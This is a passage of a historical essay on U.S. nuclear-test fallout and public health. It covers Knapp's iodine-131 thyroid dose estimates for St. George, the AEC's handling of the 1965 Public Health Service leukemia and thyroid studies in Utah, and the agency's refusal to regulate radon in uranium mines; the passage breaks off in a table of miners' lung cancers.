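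| Estimate for infants in St. George | Thyroid dose from Harry, in rads | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Knapp, June 1963 | 120–440 | Gamma rate over open fields |
| St. Louis committee | 100–700 | Gamma rate, and beta activity in fallout trays |
| Mays | 68, uncertain by a factor of 4 | Beta activity in the air |

With an uncertainty of a factor of 4 either way, Mays's estimate runs from 17 to 272 rads, so the three ranges overlap between 120 and 272. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Knapp and the St. Louis committee both relied on gamma readings, and Mays's range is so wide that it would overlap with almost any serious estimate. But even 17 rads would have been more than five times the 3.0 roentgens that Dunning gave as the town's external dose from all the tests before 1957. Knapp's June range was 40 to nearly 150 times Dunning's figure.

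The effect of such doses on the children was uncertain. Mays started from a study of children treated with X-rays, which suggested that giving one rad to each of a million infants would cause 35 thyroid cancers over their lifetimes. At Knapp's doses, that would mean between two and nine cancers among the 565 infants in the county around St. George. Mays put the chance of a natural case among them by age fifteen at about one in a hundred. If iodine-131 was only a tenth as harmful as X-rays, as one experiment on adult rats suggested, the expected number of cancers from the radiation would fall to between 0.2 and 0.9. If radiation caused cancer only above some threshold, and these doses were below it, they would cause none.

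### The dispute inside the AEC

Knapp had been working on the problem for months before his March draft. On 13 September 1962 he sent Charles Dunham, who directed the division, a memorandum with a report on radioiodine marked "Official use only". Dunham replied on 24 October with a memorandum about average and above-average thyroid doses to American children, which carried the same marking.

By 1 June 1963 Knapp had a longer paper ready, which became the Atomic Energy Commission's *Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids Following a Single Deposition*. He sent it to Spofford English, the assistant general manager for research, on 6 June. On 14 June Dunning, now deputy director of the Division of Operational Safety, criticized it in an eighteen-page memorandum to Nathan Woodruff.

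Woodruff, who ran the division, passed on to Dunham the same day only the technical comments from the longer memorandum. Three days later he forwarded the rest, endorsed all of it, and sent copies to two of the AEC's assistant managers (Woodruff, 1963, *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human Thyroids"*). Dunning had evidently raised objections that Woodruff did not consider technical. They might have concerned publication, the public's reaction or just the tone of the paper, but Woodruff did not specify which in his covering note.

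Dunning was an obvious person to ask because he had worked on fallout doses for years, but he was also an awkward choice. If Knapp was right, the external doses Dunning had compiled for the public left out most of the exposure of some children, and in his 1955 criteria he had told monitors to look for contaminated food in far too few places. Knapp had also criticized the recent monitoring. Both men worked for the AEC, so the dispute was not simply between the agency and an outside critic. But the division responsible for safety during the tests was now judging evidence that its own precautions had been inadequate.

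Even so, a fair reviewer could have found plenty to question in Knapp's method, particularly as applied to St. George:

- The ratio of iodine to gamma radiation may have been different. Knapp relied on evidence that fallout landing between 6 and 36 hours after a shot contained roughly the expected share of iodine. Harry's cloud reached St. George in less than four hours. Larger particles fall sooner and can carry less iodine, in which case his estimate would be too high.
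- Harry was a much larger device than Small Boy and exploded much higher above the ground. Knapp acknowledged that the design of the weapon, the type of grass, the weather and the feeding of the cows all affected the result. Cows on stored hay would have produced much cleaner milk.
- Infants may have drunk less milk than he assumed. His March draft used a liter a day, but it also listed rural children's actual consumption among the questions that still needed study. An infant who drank half a liter would have received half the dose.
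- The underlying measurements were poor. Different groups' gamma readings seemed to differ by a factor of two or three. In one air sample from 1962, the listed components added up to more than the total, and iodine-131 supposedly made up 26 percent of the activity when theory allowed about 1 percent. Knapp pointed this out himself.

Other evidence suggested that Knapp's milk levels were not too high. John Garner, who had studied the contamination from the 1957 reactor accident at Windscale in England, estimated milk levels under the worst conditions in British farming. His estimate works out to about 160,000 picocuries per liter for each unit of r₀, well above Knapp's maximum. Dunning's own paper on the effects of nuclear war, which he prepared for congressional hearings in 1959, also gave high figures. Notes filed with the Utah health department's letter converted them into Knapp's terms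 as 80,000 to 600,000 picocuries per liter. A cautious planner might prefer high estimates for a war, but anyone who accepted Dunning's figures could hardly dismiss Knapp's milk levels as impossibly high.

Knapp answered within two weeks. By then he had moved to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization working for the Pentagon. He enclosed his reply to Dunning and Woodruff in a letter to Dunham dated 27 June 1963, and sent copies to seventeen people. Five of them belonged to a special committee reviewing the paper. Wright Langham chaired it, and the other members were Cyril Comar, Julian Nielson, Oliver Placak and John Gofman, whose own quarrel with the AEC began several years later.

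An unsigned paper in the AEC's files, *Comments on "Environmental and Genetic Factors"*, says that an ad hoc committee of experts, presumably Langham's, gave Knapp's method "a critical appraisal". The phrase implies that the committee found faults in the method, but not that it rejected his conclusion or opposed publication. The paper itself went further and called both Knapp's method and Mays's "quite unreliable".

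That judgment was defensible but did not help the AEC much, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. The writer offered no better figure for the thyroid dose and accepted in the same comments that people could receive much larger iodine doses from food than from the air. The AEC could reasonably say that nobody knew the dose in St. George, but that meant it could not justify calling the dose safe.

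### Disputed in 1963, unstudied in 1953

The AEC published Knapp's paper in 1963, and the Joint Committee included it in the record of its fallout hearings that August. Mays and Eric Reiss of the St. Louis committee testified at the same hearings. An article in *Nature*, *Iodine-131 Fallout in Milk*, soon extended Knapp's relation between gamma readings and iodine-131 in milk to thyroid doses. Outsiders could therefore examine and debate the method less than three months after he finished the paper.

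Knapp's finding was disputed but not suppressed. If Dunning's other comments urged the AEC to withhold the paper, they would be evidence of a failed attempt at suppression. The official abstract describes the measurements from 1962 and the formulas but doesn't mention St. George, so anyone who read only the abstract would have missed the most disturbing result, which was available in the hearing record.

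The case that the finding was delayed is stronger, since Knapp had sent Dunham a report nearly a year before the hearings. But his estimate for St. George was still changing between March and June, and part of that time went into ordinary scientific work and review. Doubts about an estimate can be a sincere reason for withholding it. Before the hearings, Mays had calculated how many cancers to expect among Utah's children, but he withheld the numbers until 1966, mainly because he didn't trust his dose estimates.

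The more serious failure had occurred ten years earlier, when monitors chose not to collect milk samples after Harry because they wanted to avoid alarming people. Within two months, less than 1 percent of the iodine remained. The dose to the children of St. George had gone unstudied, at least partly by choice, so Knapp had to infer it from a gamma reading. This made his estimate easy to attack, and the AEC's defenders could complain in the 1960s about the lack of direct evidence that the agency's own monitors had declined to collect.

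An early milk sample would have been useful to families as well as scientists. The gamma rate in St. George's milk area was about 135 times the level at which Knapp later wanted officials to alert cow owners. In 1953 parents could have switched to powdered milk for a few weeks at little cost, and the tests could have continued.

### From one town to the whole country

Knapp and the St. Louis committee had concentrated on southern Utah, where they expected the highest individual doses. Mays was more concerned about the north-central part of the state, where far more people lived. In 1966 he estimated that about 250,000 Utah infants had received average thyroid doses of 1.3 to 10 rads from the tests of 1951 to 1962.

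Average doses across the state were low, but many more children were exposed. Using a linear model and the same X-ray figures as for St. George, Mays calculated that the statewide exposure would cause 11 to 88 thyroid cancers, compared with two to nine among the more heavily exposed infants in the south. Most of the harm might therefore have occurred outside the areas with the highest doses. Contamination also did not reliably fall with distance from the test site. In 1962 Pendleton's group found its highest milk levels more than 400 miles away in northeastern Utah, where rain could bring down more debris and plants on wet pasture took up more of it.

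Mays acknowledged that his data were limited. He had milk measurements for 1957, 1958 and 1962. For 1952 and 1953 he relied on fallout trays in Salt Lake City, each of which recorded a single shot and gave little information about fallout on the pastures. For 1951 and 1955 he had only the explosive yield of the tests during the growing season, and he allowed for a tenfold error in either direction. He suggested that scientists might still learn something by testing preserved thyroid tissue or milk from the time for iodine-129, a very long-lived isotope of iodine.

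In his 1966 article, Mays described his own method of estimating doses in St. George as less reliable than the others and used Knapp's estimate of 120 to 440 rads to calculate the risk to the town's children. Arthur Wolff of the Public Health Service commented that Mays's approach to the doses was reasonable but that several of his assumptions were too simple.

In 1997, thirty-four years after Knapp's paper, the National Cancer Institute published a reconstruction of iodine-131 doses across the United States. Its scientists faced the same gap in the milk records for the early tests that Knapp had faced. Two committees then reviewed the work for the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Exposure of the American People to Iodine-131 from Nevada Nuclear-Bomb Tests* (1999). The cancer institute had asked them to do as much of the review as possible in public.

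## The 1965 health studies in Utah

Knapp and Mays could only calculate how much illness fallout should have caused, whereas the Public Health Service looked for actual cases. At the fallout hearings of August 1963, Representative Melvin Price urged the government, on behalf of the Joint Committee, to find out whether exposure had increased thyroid cancer or other diseases. Within days, the Surgeon General, who headed the Service, promised more studies. By the summer of 1965 the Service had drafted a paper on leukemia in southwestern Utah and planned to examine about 2,000 schoolchildren there. The AEC could comment on this work but had no authority to stop it.

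### Leukemia in two counties

Edward Weiss of the Public Health Service collected the death certificates that named leukemia in Washington and Iron counties, whose main towns are St. George and Cedar City. In *Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah* (1965), he counted 28 deaths between 1950 and 1964 in a population averaging about 20,600. He would have expected 19.2 at the national rates for white people of the same ages and sexes. If the counties' true risk matched the national rate, chance alone would produce 28 or more deaths about 3.5 percent of the time.

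Weiss also compared the counties with Brooklyn, New York, because only Brooklyn had suitable rates for each type of leukemia. This gave nearly the same total:

| Type of leukemia | Deaths observed | Deaths expected at Brooklyn rates |
|---|---|---|
| Acute granulocytic | 6 | 5.3 |
| Acute lymphatic | 6 | 2.1 |
| Other acute | 1 | 2.3 |
| Chronic granulocytic | 4 | 3.3 |
| Chronic lymphatic | 8 | 4.7 |
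| Other chronic | 3 | 2.3 |
| All types | 28 | 19.9 |

Six of the deaths occurred in 1959, three among children in Washington County and three among elderly people in Iron County. Weiss was most interested in seven people who had fallen ill in 1959 and 1960. He wrote that only their long residence in the area connected them with fallout. He also noticed that most of the people who died in those two years were not the ones who accounted for the excess over the whole period.

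Public Health Service doctors reviewed the medical records and could not confirm leukemia in three of the 28 cases. In one case, the doctor who signed the death certificate had attended the patient only on the day he died. Leaving out all three would raise the probability of a chance result to about 12 percent. But that figure is too high, because the national figures used for comparison also included doubtful diagnoses.

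Another weakness probably made the excess look smaller. Three of the 28 people had fallen ill before the first Nevada test in 1951, and the heaviest fallout came in 1953. The counties had 7 deaths from 1950 to 1954 and 21 from 1955 to 1964. Spreading the expected deaths evenly over the years gives about 6.4 for the first period and 12.8 for the second, so nearly all the excess came after the heavy fallout. This is suggestive, but with so few deaths it is easy to find a pattern by choosing where to divide the years.

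### A plan to examine the schoolchildren

The second project came from dentists and geneticists at the National Institutes of Health, the Service's research arm. Their April 1965 draft is attached to a memorandum by Gordon Dunning, by then acting director of the AEC's Division of Operational Safety (Dunning (1965), in *PHS Studies in Utah*). About 1,500 of Washington County's 3,400 schoolchildren had been alive in 1953. The researchers wanted to examine all of them, and perhaps 500 younger children, in ten school days.

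Tooth enamel forms in a known order and then stays as it is, so an injury in 1953 should have marked particular teeth, depending on the child's age at the time. The researchers could test for this by comparing a child's damaged teeth with the child's other teeth or with those of siblings. They would also look for patches of a different color in the iris, which some scientists had linked to X-ray exposure before birth.

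Three doctors would independently feel each child's neck for thyroid lumps, and would count a gland as nodular only if all three found one. The researchers expected fewer than twenty abnormal cases and wanted to use the results as a baseline for later examinations. They also proposed to test how well the children could taste and smell certain chemicals, which was unrelated to fallout.

### From June to September

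Weiss sent Dunning the proposal on 1 June. Dunning drafted a reply the next day but never sent it. He supported the thyroid study, mainly because people had alleged that fallout caused thyroid cancer. He wrote that the study was unlikely to give a definite answer, but that the Service should do it "even in desperation, in the hope of obtaining a better response to the allegations". He knew of no similar "public relations need" for the other examinations. If the geneticists simply wanted to use a convenient group of children, he thought they should say so and not present their work as research on fallout.

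Dunning's point about the taste and smell tests was reasonable. His advice to concentrate on children exposed in 1953 was also scientifically sound, because averaging over all the years of testing could hide an effect. But he valued the thyroid study as a way of answering the AEC's critics, which suggests he had already decided what it should find.

Dunning discussed the proposal with Dunham of the Division of Biology and Medicine. They concluded that trying to stop the Service might do the AEC "more harm than good". Instead, Dunning telephoned Weiss on 14 June, explained his objections, and suggested that there were better reasons than fallout for doing the studies.

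The Service sent Dunham the leukemia draft on 30 July, and he passed it to Dunning on 23 August. The next day Dunning learned that the Service was about to announce the school examinations. On 27 August he wrote to Dwight Ink, the assistant general manager who handled the AEC's relations with the Service. He warned that doctors from Washington would probably set up a headquarters in southern Utah and examine 2,000 children "under the banner of fallout". Even so, he thought it might be unwise to stop them. He proposed that the AEC's technical staff state their criticisms more formally, in the hope of "averting a potential fallout scare".

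The Service was also trying to limit publicity. On the same day, its press officer, Judson Hardy, sent the announcement to Utah's health director with instructions for handling reporters. Hardy (1965) said the Service would not give out dose estimates and would refer anyone who insisted to the 1963 hearings or the AEC's press office. He wanted everyone involved to discourage outside reporters and photographers from going to St. George because they might disrupt the examinations. This concern was reasonable with 2,000 children to examine in two weeks, but the instructions also left the AEC as the main source of information about the doses.

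On 1 September an official from the office of the President's science adviser asked what the government's liability would be if the examinations found injuries possibly due to radiation. The agencies met the next day with three government lawyers. *Meeting of PHS-AEC representatives re Utah study* (Hardy, 1965) records that Ink said the AEC's commissioners were concerned about the leukemia paper, which they had only just seen. The science adviser's representative suspected that the Service had failed to keep the AEC informed. Donald Chadwick, who ran the Service's Division of Radiological Health, showed that his staff had often been in touch with Dunham. Hardy concluded that the failure had been inside the AEC, although nobody at the meeting said so.

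Dunning attacked the leukemia paper's scientific validity. He also objected to using Safford, Arizona, as the comparison town for the thyroid study and wanted another town in Utah instead. A Utah town might have been more similar in diet and ancestry, but fallout had reached much of the state, so its children might have been exposed too.

On liability, the officials agreed that existing medical care arrangements would be enough for a few cases. If there were many cases or lawsuits, they would deal with them one by one. The AEC would suggest changes to the wording of the leukemia paper and the press release. Hardy recorded no conclusion that the paper or the examinations should be delayed.

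Ink sent the commissioners a draft letter on 7 September for discussion the following morning (Ink (1965)). In the final version of 10 September, the Atomic Energy Commission (1965) assured Surgeon General Luther Terry that it favored epidemiological studies in southern Utah, but said its staff had serious reservations about whether these particular studies would produce clear results. It asked Terry to have the Service's other epidemiologists review Weiss's paper and to find out how much the figures varied among other small populations. It also said the two agencies' press officers were revising the announcement to "minimize unwarranted concern" among the children and their parents.

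The revisions were subtle and did not simply remove the alarming parts. In its first draft, the Public Health Service (1965) said it wanted to know whether people had suffered physical effects "associated with their proximity to the test site", without using the word "fallout". The edited draft mentioned fallout but described a search for a "statistically meaningful relationship" between "naturally occurring" defects and exposures that people "might have" received. It also gave Safford's distance from Washington County instead of from the test site.

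*Review of Proposed PHS Public Announcement on Utah Studies*, a memorandum from the AEC's information office, contains some of the new wording and is probably its source. The office wanted to remove suggestions that "cannot be backed by physical evidence". This objection was fair where the draft implied that a dentist could see damage to a single cell and know that radiation had caused it. But calling the defects "naturally occurring" assumed part of what the doctors were supposed to find out. Both drafts mentioned that the Service had been studying leukemia deaths since 1959, without giving the result.

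### The AEC's objections to the leukemia paper

AEC staff made eleven points in *Comments on "Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah"*. The best one concerned the size of the dose. They took an estimate by the biologist E. B. Lewis that one rad would cause one leukemia case a year in every million people. If all 21,000 residents had received 5 roentgens at the beginning of the period, the extra cases over fifteen years would be

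21,000 × 5 × 15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1.6.

Weiss had found about nine extra deaths. Unless the doses or Lewis's risk figure were several times too low, fallout could explain only a small part of the excess. But by the same reasoning, a study of two small counties could not rule out deaths from fallout. Even if Weiss had found exactly 19 deaths, the tests might have caused one or two of them.

The comments also pointed out that the excess was almost entirely in lymphatic leukemia. Most radiation-induced cases among Japanese bomb survivors and British X-ray patients had been granulocytic, and nobody had linked the chronic lymphatic form to radiation. This was a strong objection to counting the eight chronic lymphatic deaths. Without them, Weiss would have had 20 deaths against the roughly 15 expected from the Brooklyn rates, a difference that chance would produce about one time in seven. The objection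 did not account for the excess of acute lymphatic leukemia, which had killed five people under twenty when Weiss expected 1.5.

The staff's argument about age was weaker. They noted that about two-thirds of the excess deaths were among people over 35, although scientists generally thought children were more sensitive to radiation. But leukemia is more common in older people, so Weiss had expected more deaths among them. Deaths exceeded the expected number by about 58 percent among those under 25 and 50 percent among those over 35. The ages of those who died neither showed nor ruled out a special risk to children.

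The staff also doubted that Weiss had used the counties' actual population by age and sex. His version of 14 September lists an estimated average for each group. Errors in these estimates could have affected the result, especially for the elderly, but the expected number of deaths would have to rise by 46 percent to eliminate the excess. A mistake that large seems unlikely in a population that the government had counted in 1950 and 1960.

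They were right to distrust the cluster of deaths in 1959. Weiss had calculated that the chance of six or more deaths in a particular year was less than 2 percent. But the chance of that happening in at least one of fifteen years was closer to one in five. Also, one of the children who died in 1959 had been conceived more than a year after the heavy fallout of 1953.

The staff similarly argued that, among some 3,000 American counties, a number would differ from the national average as much as these two did. That would be a good objection if Weiss had searched the country for counties with high leukemia rates. But he studied these two because they were downwind, and the Service had begun collecting their death certificates before the deaths of 1959.

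The criticisms gave good reasons not to blame fallout for all nine extra deaths, but they were less successful in showing that there was no excess. They also had little effect on the paper. Four days after the AEC's letter, Weiss's version still contained the calculation for 1959, the comparison with Brooklyn and the total of 28 deaths.

The staff's comments on the school examinations had a more serious flaw. In *Comments on "Environmental and Genetic Factors"*, they argued that people exposed to 2 to 4 roentgens were not a "profitable group" to study, but that figure was only the external dose. Knapp had estimated far higher doses to infants' thyroids, and doubts about his figures were a reason to examine the children. The staff did sensibly want researchers to establish where each child had been in 1953 and to trace those who had moved away.

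The leukemia paper apparently never reached a scientific journal, and in 1984 Johnson still had to cite it as a written communication. Chadwick reported the excess to the Surgeon General in October 1965 and said that nobody could yet judge its significance. Weiss had planned to include the study in a larger analysis of deaths from all causes in Utah and Nevada, which is an ordinary reason for waiting. The surviving papers contain AEC requests to change the wording but no order to withhold the result, so on this evidence the finding was delayed rather than suppressed. Still, the Public Health Service could have published the count of 28 deaths against an expected 19, with the necessary warnings, and let other scientists debate it.

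### Lumps in the thyroid

The examinations began in St. George on 17 September and ended in Arizona on the 30th. Results varied with how many doctors had to agree:

| Finding | Washington County, Utah | Graham County, Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| Children examined | About 2,000 to 2,200 | About 1,400 |
| Possible nodules, referred to outside specialists | 70 | 25 |
| Nodules according to at least two of three doctors | 40 | 8 |
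| Nodules according to all six doctors on re-examination | 17 | 0 |
| Thyroiditis diagnosed or strongly suspected by March 1966 | 9 | 3 |
| Thyroid cancer found by March 1966 | 0 | 0 |

The Arizona figure for agreement among all six doctors comes from an AEC status report that autumn. By all three measures, nodules were more common in Utah. With 70 cases against 25, chance would rarely produce so large a difference. But the doctors knew which county they were in, and may have felt more carefully for nodules where they expected them. Thyroid disease also seems to have been relatively common in Washington County for a long time.

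Chadwick wrote to the Surgeon General on 4 October about what to tell the public (Public Health Service's *Thyroid abnormalities revealed by field study of Utah and Arizona students*). The examiners wanted biopsies, and the parents knew only that their children needed more tests. Chadwick feared that exaggerated news reports could hamper weapons testing and peaceful nuclear energy, but also that the appearance of a cover-up would do "great damage to the reputation of the Federal Government". He recommended issuing a statement without waiting for reporters to ask. But if doctors found harm that fallout might have caused, he wanted the President to decide how to release the information, taking defense and foreign policy into account.

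A week later, in the Public Health Service's *Utah-Nevada Population Study*, Chadwick explained that since the summer of 1962 his division had cleared every news release on test fallout with the White House. The division also sent drafts to the AEC for comment. So moving the health studies to another agency had not freed them from the government's interest in testing. The Service's doctors could choose what to investigate and report bad news to their superiors, but they had less freedom to tell the public.

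Three outside specialists re-examined the children in November and mostly confirmed the nodules. Doctors then admitted thirteen of the Utah children to a Salt Lake City hospital without publicity, according to Time's *radiation fallout in utah*. On 16 March 1966 the Public Health Service (1966) announced that it had found no thyroid cancer. It had found several cases of thyroiditis, an inflammation of the gland, but nobody had linked that condition to radiation. The announcement gave the number of children the specialists had seen in each of the two counties, but not the rates of nodules. Robert Pendleton, who had found contaminated milk in Utah in 1962, called the announcement "the same old bunkum". Time reported that tests had cleared only eight of the thirteen children by then.

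The absence of cancer was weak evidence about the effects of fallout. Even at Knapp's doses, Mays expected fewer than ten thyroid cancers over the exposed infants' lifetimes, and in 1966 they were only about thirteen years old. The difference in thyroiditis was also too small to prove much. If the risk had been the same in both counties, chance alone would have put at least nine of the twelve cases in the Utah county about one time in five. Weiss and his colleagues published the results of the school survey in 1971.

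### Later studies

Scientists returned to leukemia in the late 1970s. A 1979 report described an increase in leukemia deaths among children exposed to fallout in Utah, but no consistent pattern for other childhood cancers. It left open whether fallout or some unknown factor was responsible. *Childhood leukemia and fallout from the Nevada nuclear tests*, published in *Science*, tested this association with national death records from 1950 to 1978 and found no pattern over time or place that supported it. The paper explained that southern Utah had had unusually few leukemia deaths from 1944 to 1949, so a return to normal would look like an increase.

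That explanation cannot account for an excess over other places during the same period. *Cancer mortality and radioactive fallout in southwestern Utah* compared three counties with the rest of the state and counted only people born before 1958. The overall cancer death rate was no higher in the three counties, but they had more leukemia deaths from 1955 to 1980 than expected from rates in the rest of Utah. The study gives some support to Weiss, though it probably counted many of the same deaths. The rest of the state had also received some fallout, which would make an effect harder to see.

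Johnson found a much larger effect. He followed 4,125 members of Mormon families who had lived in southwestern Utah in 1951, and compared their cancers with those of all Utah Mormons from 1967 to 1975. He counted 288 cases where he expected 179. This difference is hard to reconcile with the estimated doses. If each person had received 4 rem, the illustrative risk of one fatal cancer per 10,000 rem would imply fewer than two deaths in the group. Johnson counted cases, not deaths, but that explains little of the difference. Either people received vastly more radiation than anyone had recorded, or much of the excess came from another cause or from the way he counted cases.

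*Leukemia in Utah and radioactive fallout from the Nevada test site*, a University of Utah study, used a stronger design because it estimated each person's dose to the bone marrow from fallout measurements and the places where the person had lived. It compared 1,177 people who had died of leukemia with 5,330 who had died of other causes. Across all ages, leukemia types and periods, it found only a weak association between dose and leukemia. The overall trend was not statistically significant, although trends in some narrower groups were. This fits the AEC staff's expectation in 1965 that any effect would be small, but not the AEC's earlier public claims that there was none.

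Germain (2006) reported that a new analysis by Joseph Lyon of the University of Utah and others linked childhood exposure to radioactive iodine with thyroid tumors and autoimmune thyroiditis up to thirty years later. The association was much stronger than researchers had believed. The government's doctors had noticed thyroiditis among the schoolchildren in 1965 and could not explain it. Lyon said that the increase in benign tumors had surprised him, and he regretted that the government had stopped the examinations the year before.

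Even a good study of this kind estimates the risk to a group and can rarely show whether fallout caused a particular person's illness. That had been a central difficulty for the families in *Allen*, whose claims ultimately failed because of the government's immunity. Congress later avoided both problems with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which offered fixed payments to people who had lived in certain areas during the tests and developed certain diseases, without requiring them to prove negligence or the cause of their illness. Congress later let the program lapse, then revived and expanded it.

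## Lung cancer in uranium miners

Although the AEC judged the risks of its own tests in Nevada, it argued that others were responsible for judging the risks in uranium mines. In 1948 the agency offered a guaranteed price for all the ore that American miners could dig, and prospectors and companies opened hundreds of mines in Arizona, New Mexico, Utah and Colorado. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in the mines, according to *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter in the 1995 report of the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE).

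The AEC was the only customer, and its purchases of uranium oxide rose from about 650,000 pounds in 1950 to more than 30 million in 1959. Judge Copple recorded these figures in *Begay v. United States* (1984), a lawsuit by Navajo miners and their families that he heard in federal court in Arizona.

### Radon and the lung

Uranium ore contains radium, which decays into radon, a radioactive gas. Radon seeps out of the rock, and drilling and blasting release more of it. It blows away in an open pit but collects in a tunnel. Radon has a half-life of about four days and decays into a series of solid radioactive elements, known as radon daughters, which stick to dust and water droplets. When a miner inhales them, some stay in his lungs, where their alpha particles hit the surrounding tissue.

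Miners in the mountains between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic had been dying young for centuries. In 1879 two researchers identified the cause as cancer in the chest and reported that it killed about three-quarters of the miners. By 1932 Germany and Czechoslovakia treated it as an occupational disease that entitled miners to compensation. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute reviewed this research in English in 1942 and argued that radon was a likely cause.

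Some of his colleagues disagreed. Egon Lorenz, also at the institute, pointed to other contaminants in the mines, a possible hereditary weakness among the miners, and a calculated dose to the lungs that seemed too low to cause cancer. The objection about the dose was reasonable until 1951, when William Bale of the University of Rochester and John Harley of the AEC's New York office showed how much radiation came from the daughters. Including them made the estimated dose 76 times higher.

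These doubts concerned the cause of the European miners' cancers. No respected scientist denied that the miners had far more of them than normal. By 1941 experts had used the European data to set a limit of 10 picocuries of radon per liter of air in American plants, laboratories and offices.

Mine operators could also reduce the danger before scientists settled its cause. Fans that blow fresh air to the working face dilute the radon and carry it away before many of its radioactive daughters build up. The Public Health Service showed that ventilation worked and was relatively inexpensive, although the cost was considerable at some mines. State officials had trouble persuading operators to pay for it.

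### The beryllium precedent

In 1948 the AEC's New York Operations Office bought all of the agency's raw materials. Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist there, and Bernard Wolf, a radiologist, reported on health hazards in the mines. They recommended that the AEC write health requirements into its contracts with mine operators.

The same office had already begun imposing health requirements for beryllium, a nonradioactive metal used in bombs, which can cause a fatal lung disease. Newspapers had reported deaths around a beryllium plant in Lorain, Ohio, including those of five people who only lived nearby. In June 1948, a month before Eisenbud filed his report on the mines, the AEC set a tentative exposure limit, and the New York office insisted that every plant processing beryllium for the agency meet it. By September 1949 beryllium had killed at least 27 people connected with plants with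 AEC contracts, but ACHRE reports that nobody fell ill once the limits were in place.

The AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine and its Raw Materials Division rejected the proposal for uranium, saying the agency had no authority over safety in the mines. The New York office replied that if it bought uranium, it would control radon. The AEC then moved uranium buying to Washington. Eisenbud said that the New York office's director and many employees resigned over the move, some because they thought its purpose was to keep the AEC out of miners' health.

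Eisenbud lost the argument, but he was not alone at the AEC in this view. In May 1949 A. E. Gorman, an AEC sanitary engineer, recorded that he had told colleagues the agency had a "moral responsibility" to improve conditions because it bought so much of the ore. He too suggested a contract clause, and doubted that it would seriously affect production.

ACHRE thought the AEC protected beryllium workers and not miners mainly because beryllium made people ill quickly and newspapers reported it, while lung cancer would take more than a decade to appear. This is persuasive, because the legal doubts were much the same in both cases. The Division of Biology and Medicine had wanted to leave beryllium to the states too, but the New York office had enforced the limits anyway. Factories were easier to inspect than hundreds of scattered mines, though.

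### The legal argument

The AEC's lawyers were probably right that the agency had no authority to issue safety rules for private mines. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the U.S. Congress let the AEC set health standards for "fissionable and byproduct materials", and uranium ore was neither. Congress called it "source material", and required a license to transfer it only "after removal from its place of deposit in nature". Congress kept that phrase in the 1954 revision, and it was still in the U.S. Code in 2010. In March 1959 the AEC's general counsel, L. K. Olson, said that nothing in the legislative history of either Act suggested that Congress had meant the agency to regulate mining.

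Eisenbud, however, had proposed contract terms. In the 1946 Act, Congress had "authorized and directed" the AEC to buy source material and allowed it to guarantee prices, and nothing in the Act stopped it from refusing ore from unventilated mines. The Act required health or safety terms in contracts for research and for making fissionable material but not in purchases of ore, so a cautious lawyer could argue that Congress had perhaps left them out deliberately. But the AEC attached health terms to its beryllium contracts even though the Act did not mention beryllium.

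The AEC also faced a practical difficulty because it signed contracts with the mills that processed the ore and had no direct agreement with most mine operators. But it could have told the mills which ore it would accept. The mills' contracts already contained general health and safety clauses, and Copple found that the AEC had developed "very effective" radiation controls in mines that the mills owned.

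Copple also found that no federal agency had a right to enter mines on private land. He did not discuss a clause that let the AEC inspect uranium deposits, with or without the owner's consent, to determine their "conditions". Congress was thinking about finding uranium, and a court might have refused to apply the clause to the air in a mine. As ACHRE pointed out, the AEC could have asked Congress for clearer authority if it was in doubt.

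The agency did find the authority to act in mines it leased to private operators. In 1959 it asked the federal Bureau of Mines to inspect them every quarter, wrote enforcement terms into the leases, and closed sections of mines until the operators corrected them. Radon levels fell sharply within ten months.

### A study without warnings

In August 1949 Colorado officials asked the Public Health Service to study the uranium mines. Duncan Holaday, the sanitary engineer who directed the work, reported the following February that radon levels in four mines on the Navajo reservation were "beyond all expectations". He wanted a control program as soon as possible. At a meeting in January 1951 the Service's staff told the AEC that the levels were probably high enough to injure miners. The levels were between ten and a thousand times the limit for other workplaces. The officials at the meeting agreed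 that ventilation would help but thought it "unrealistic" to give operators a definite level to meet.

The Public Health Service later suggested a limit, the "working level," which it defined as 300 picocuries of radon daughters per liter of air. That is roughly what builds up in stagnant air containing 100 picocuries of radon per liter. The limit was about ten times as lenient as the radon limit for plants and offices, and many mines still failed to meet it. In October 1958 Surgeon General LeRoy Burney wrote to Charles Dunham, the director of the Division of Biology and Medicine, that about 1,500 men were working in some 300 mines with poor controls or none. In one state the median mine was at five times the working level, and some mines were at more than fifty times that level. Copple put the worst exposures of the decade at more than a thousand times the working level.

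Engineers measured the air and tested ventilation, while doctors examined the miners, irregularly at first and then every three years from 1954 to 1960. The Service used questionnaires, obituaries and Social Security records to follow 3,415 men who had worked underground, and kept track of 95 percent of them. This was a good way to detect a disease that takes ten to twenty years to develop, but it could protect the men in the study only if somebody acted on the radon measurements before the deaths began.

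The researchers needed the owners' permission to enter the mines. To get it, they agreed not to identify individual mines or alarm the miners. Copple explained that many miners might quit if they knew about the cancer risk, and the country badly needed uranium. Holaday said such agreements were routine in industrial surveys, but he also testified that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". The Service told the miners only that it was studying their health. Its first known written warning, a pamphlet from late 1959, mentioned lung cancer but did not indicate how large the risk was.

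The members of ACHRE disagreed about this agreement. Some thought the Service should have refused it, even if that meant giving up the study, while others thought it should have accepted and then warned the miners anyway. The Service's regulations allowed it to break a promise of confidentiality to prevent a "grave danger to the public health", so it could have warned the miners lawfully. By 1951 the researchers knew enough to justify a warning, although the agreement is usually defended on the grounds that the study eventually saved lives by proving the danger.

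The Service sent its interim report of May 1952 to mining companies and government officials, and it later published handbooks on ventilation. But its June 1952 press release began by announcing that it had found no evidence of health damage from radioactivity. This was true but uninformative, because few of the men had been mining uranium for more than five years. The Service thus shared its radon measurements with the people who ran the mines but suppressed them where the miners were concerned.

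An AEC official also tried to keep doctors from hearing about the European miners. Hueper reported that in 1952 the director of his institute, at the request of Shields Warren of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, ordered him to cut the miners' lung cancer rates from a talk to the Colorado Medical Society. Hueper declined to give the talk, and said that Warren then asked the institute to dismiss him. This is Hueper's own account, but in a memorandum that same year he complained that an AEC representative had called references to the European findings "not in the public interest". The findings were not secret, since researchers had been publishing them for more than seventy years.

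The American deaths came slowly at first:

| Date | Lung cancer among the miners | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Excess not statistically significant | Copple |
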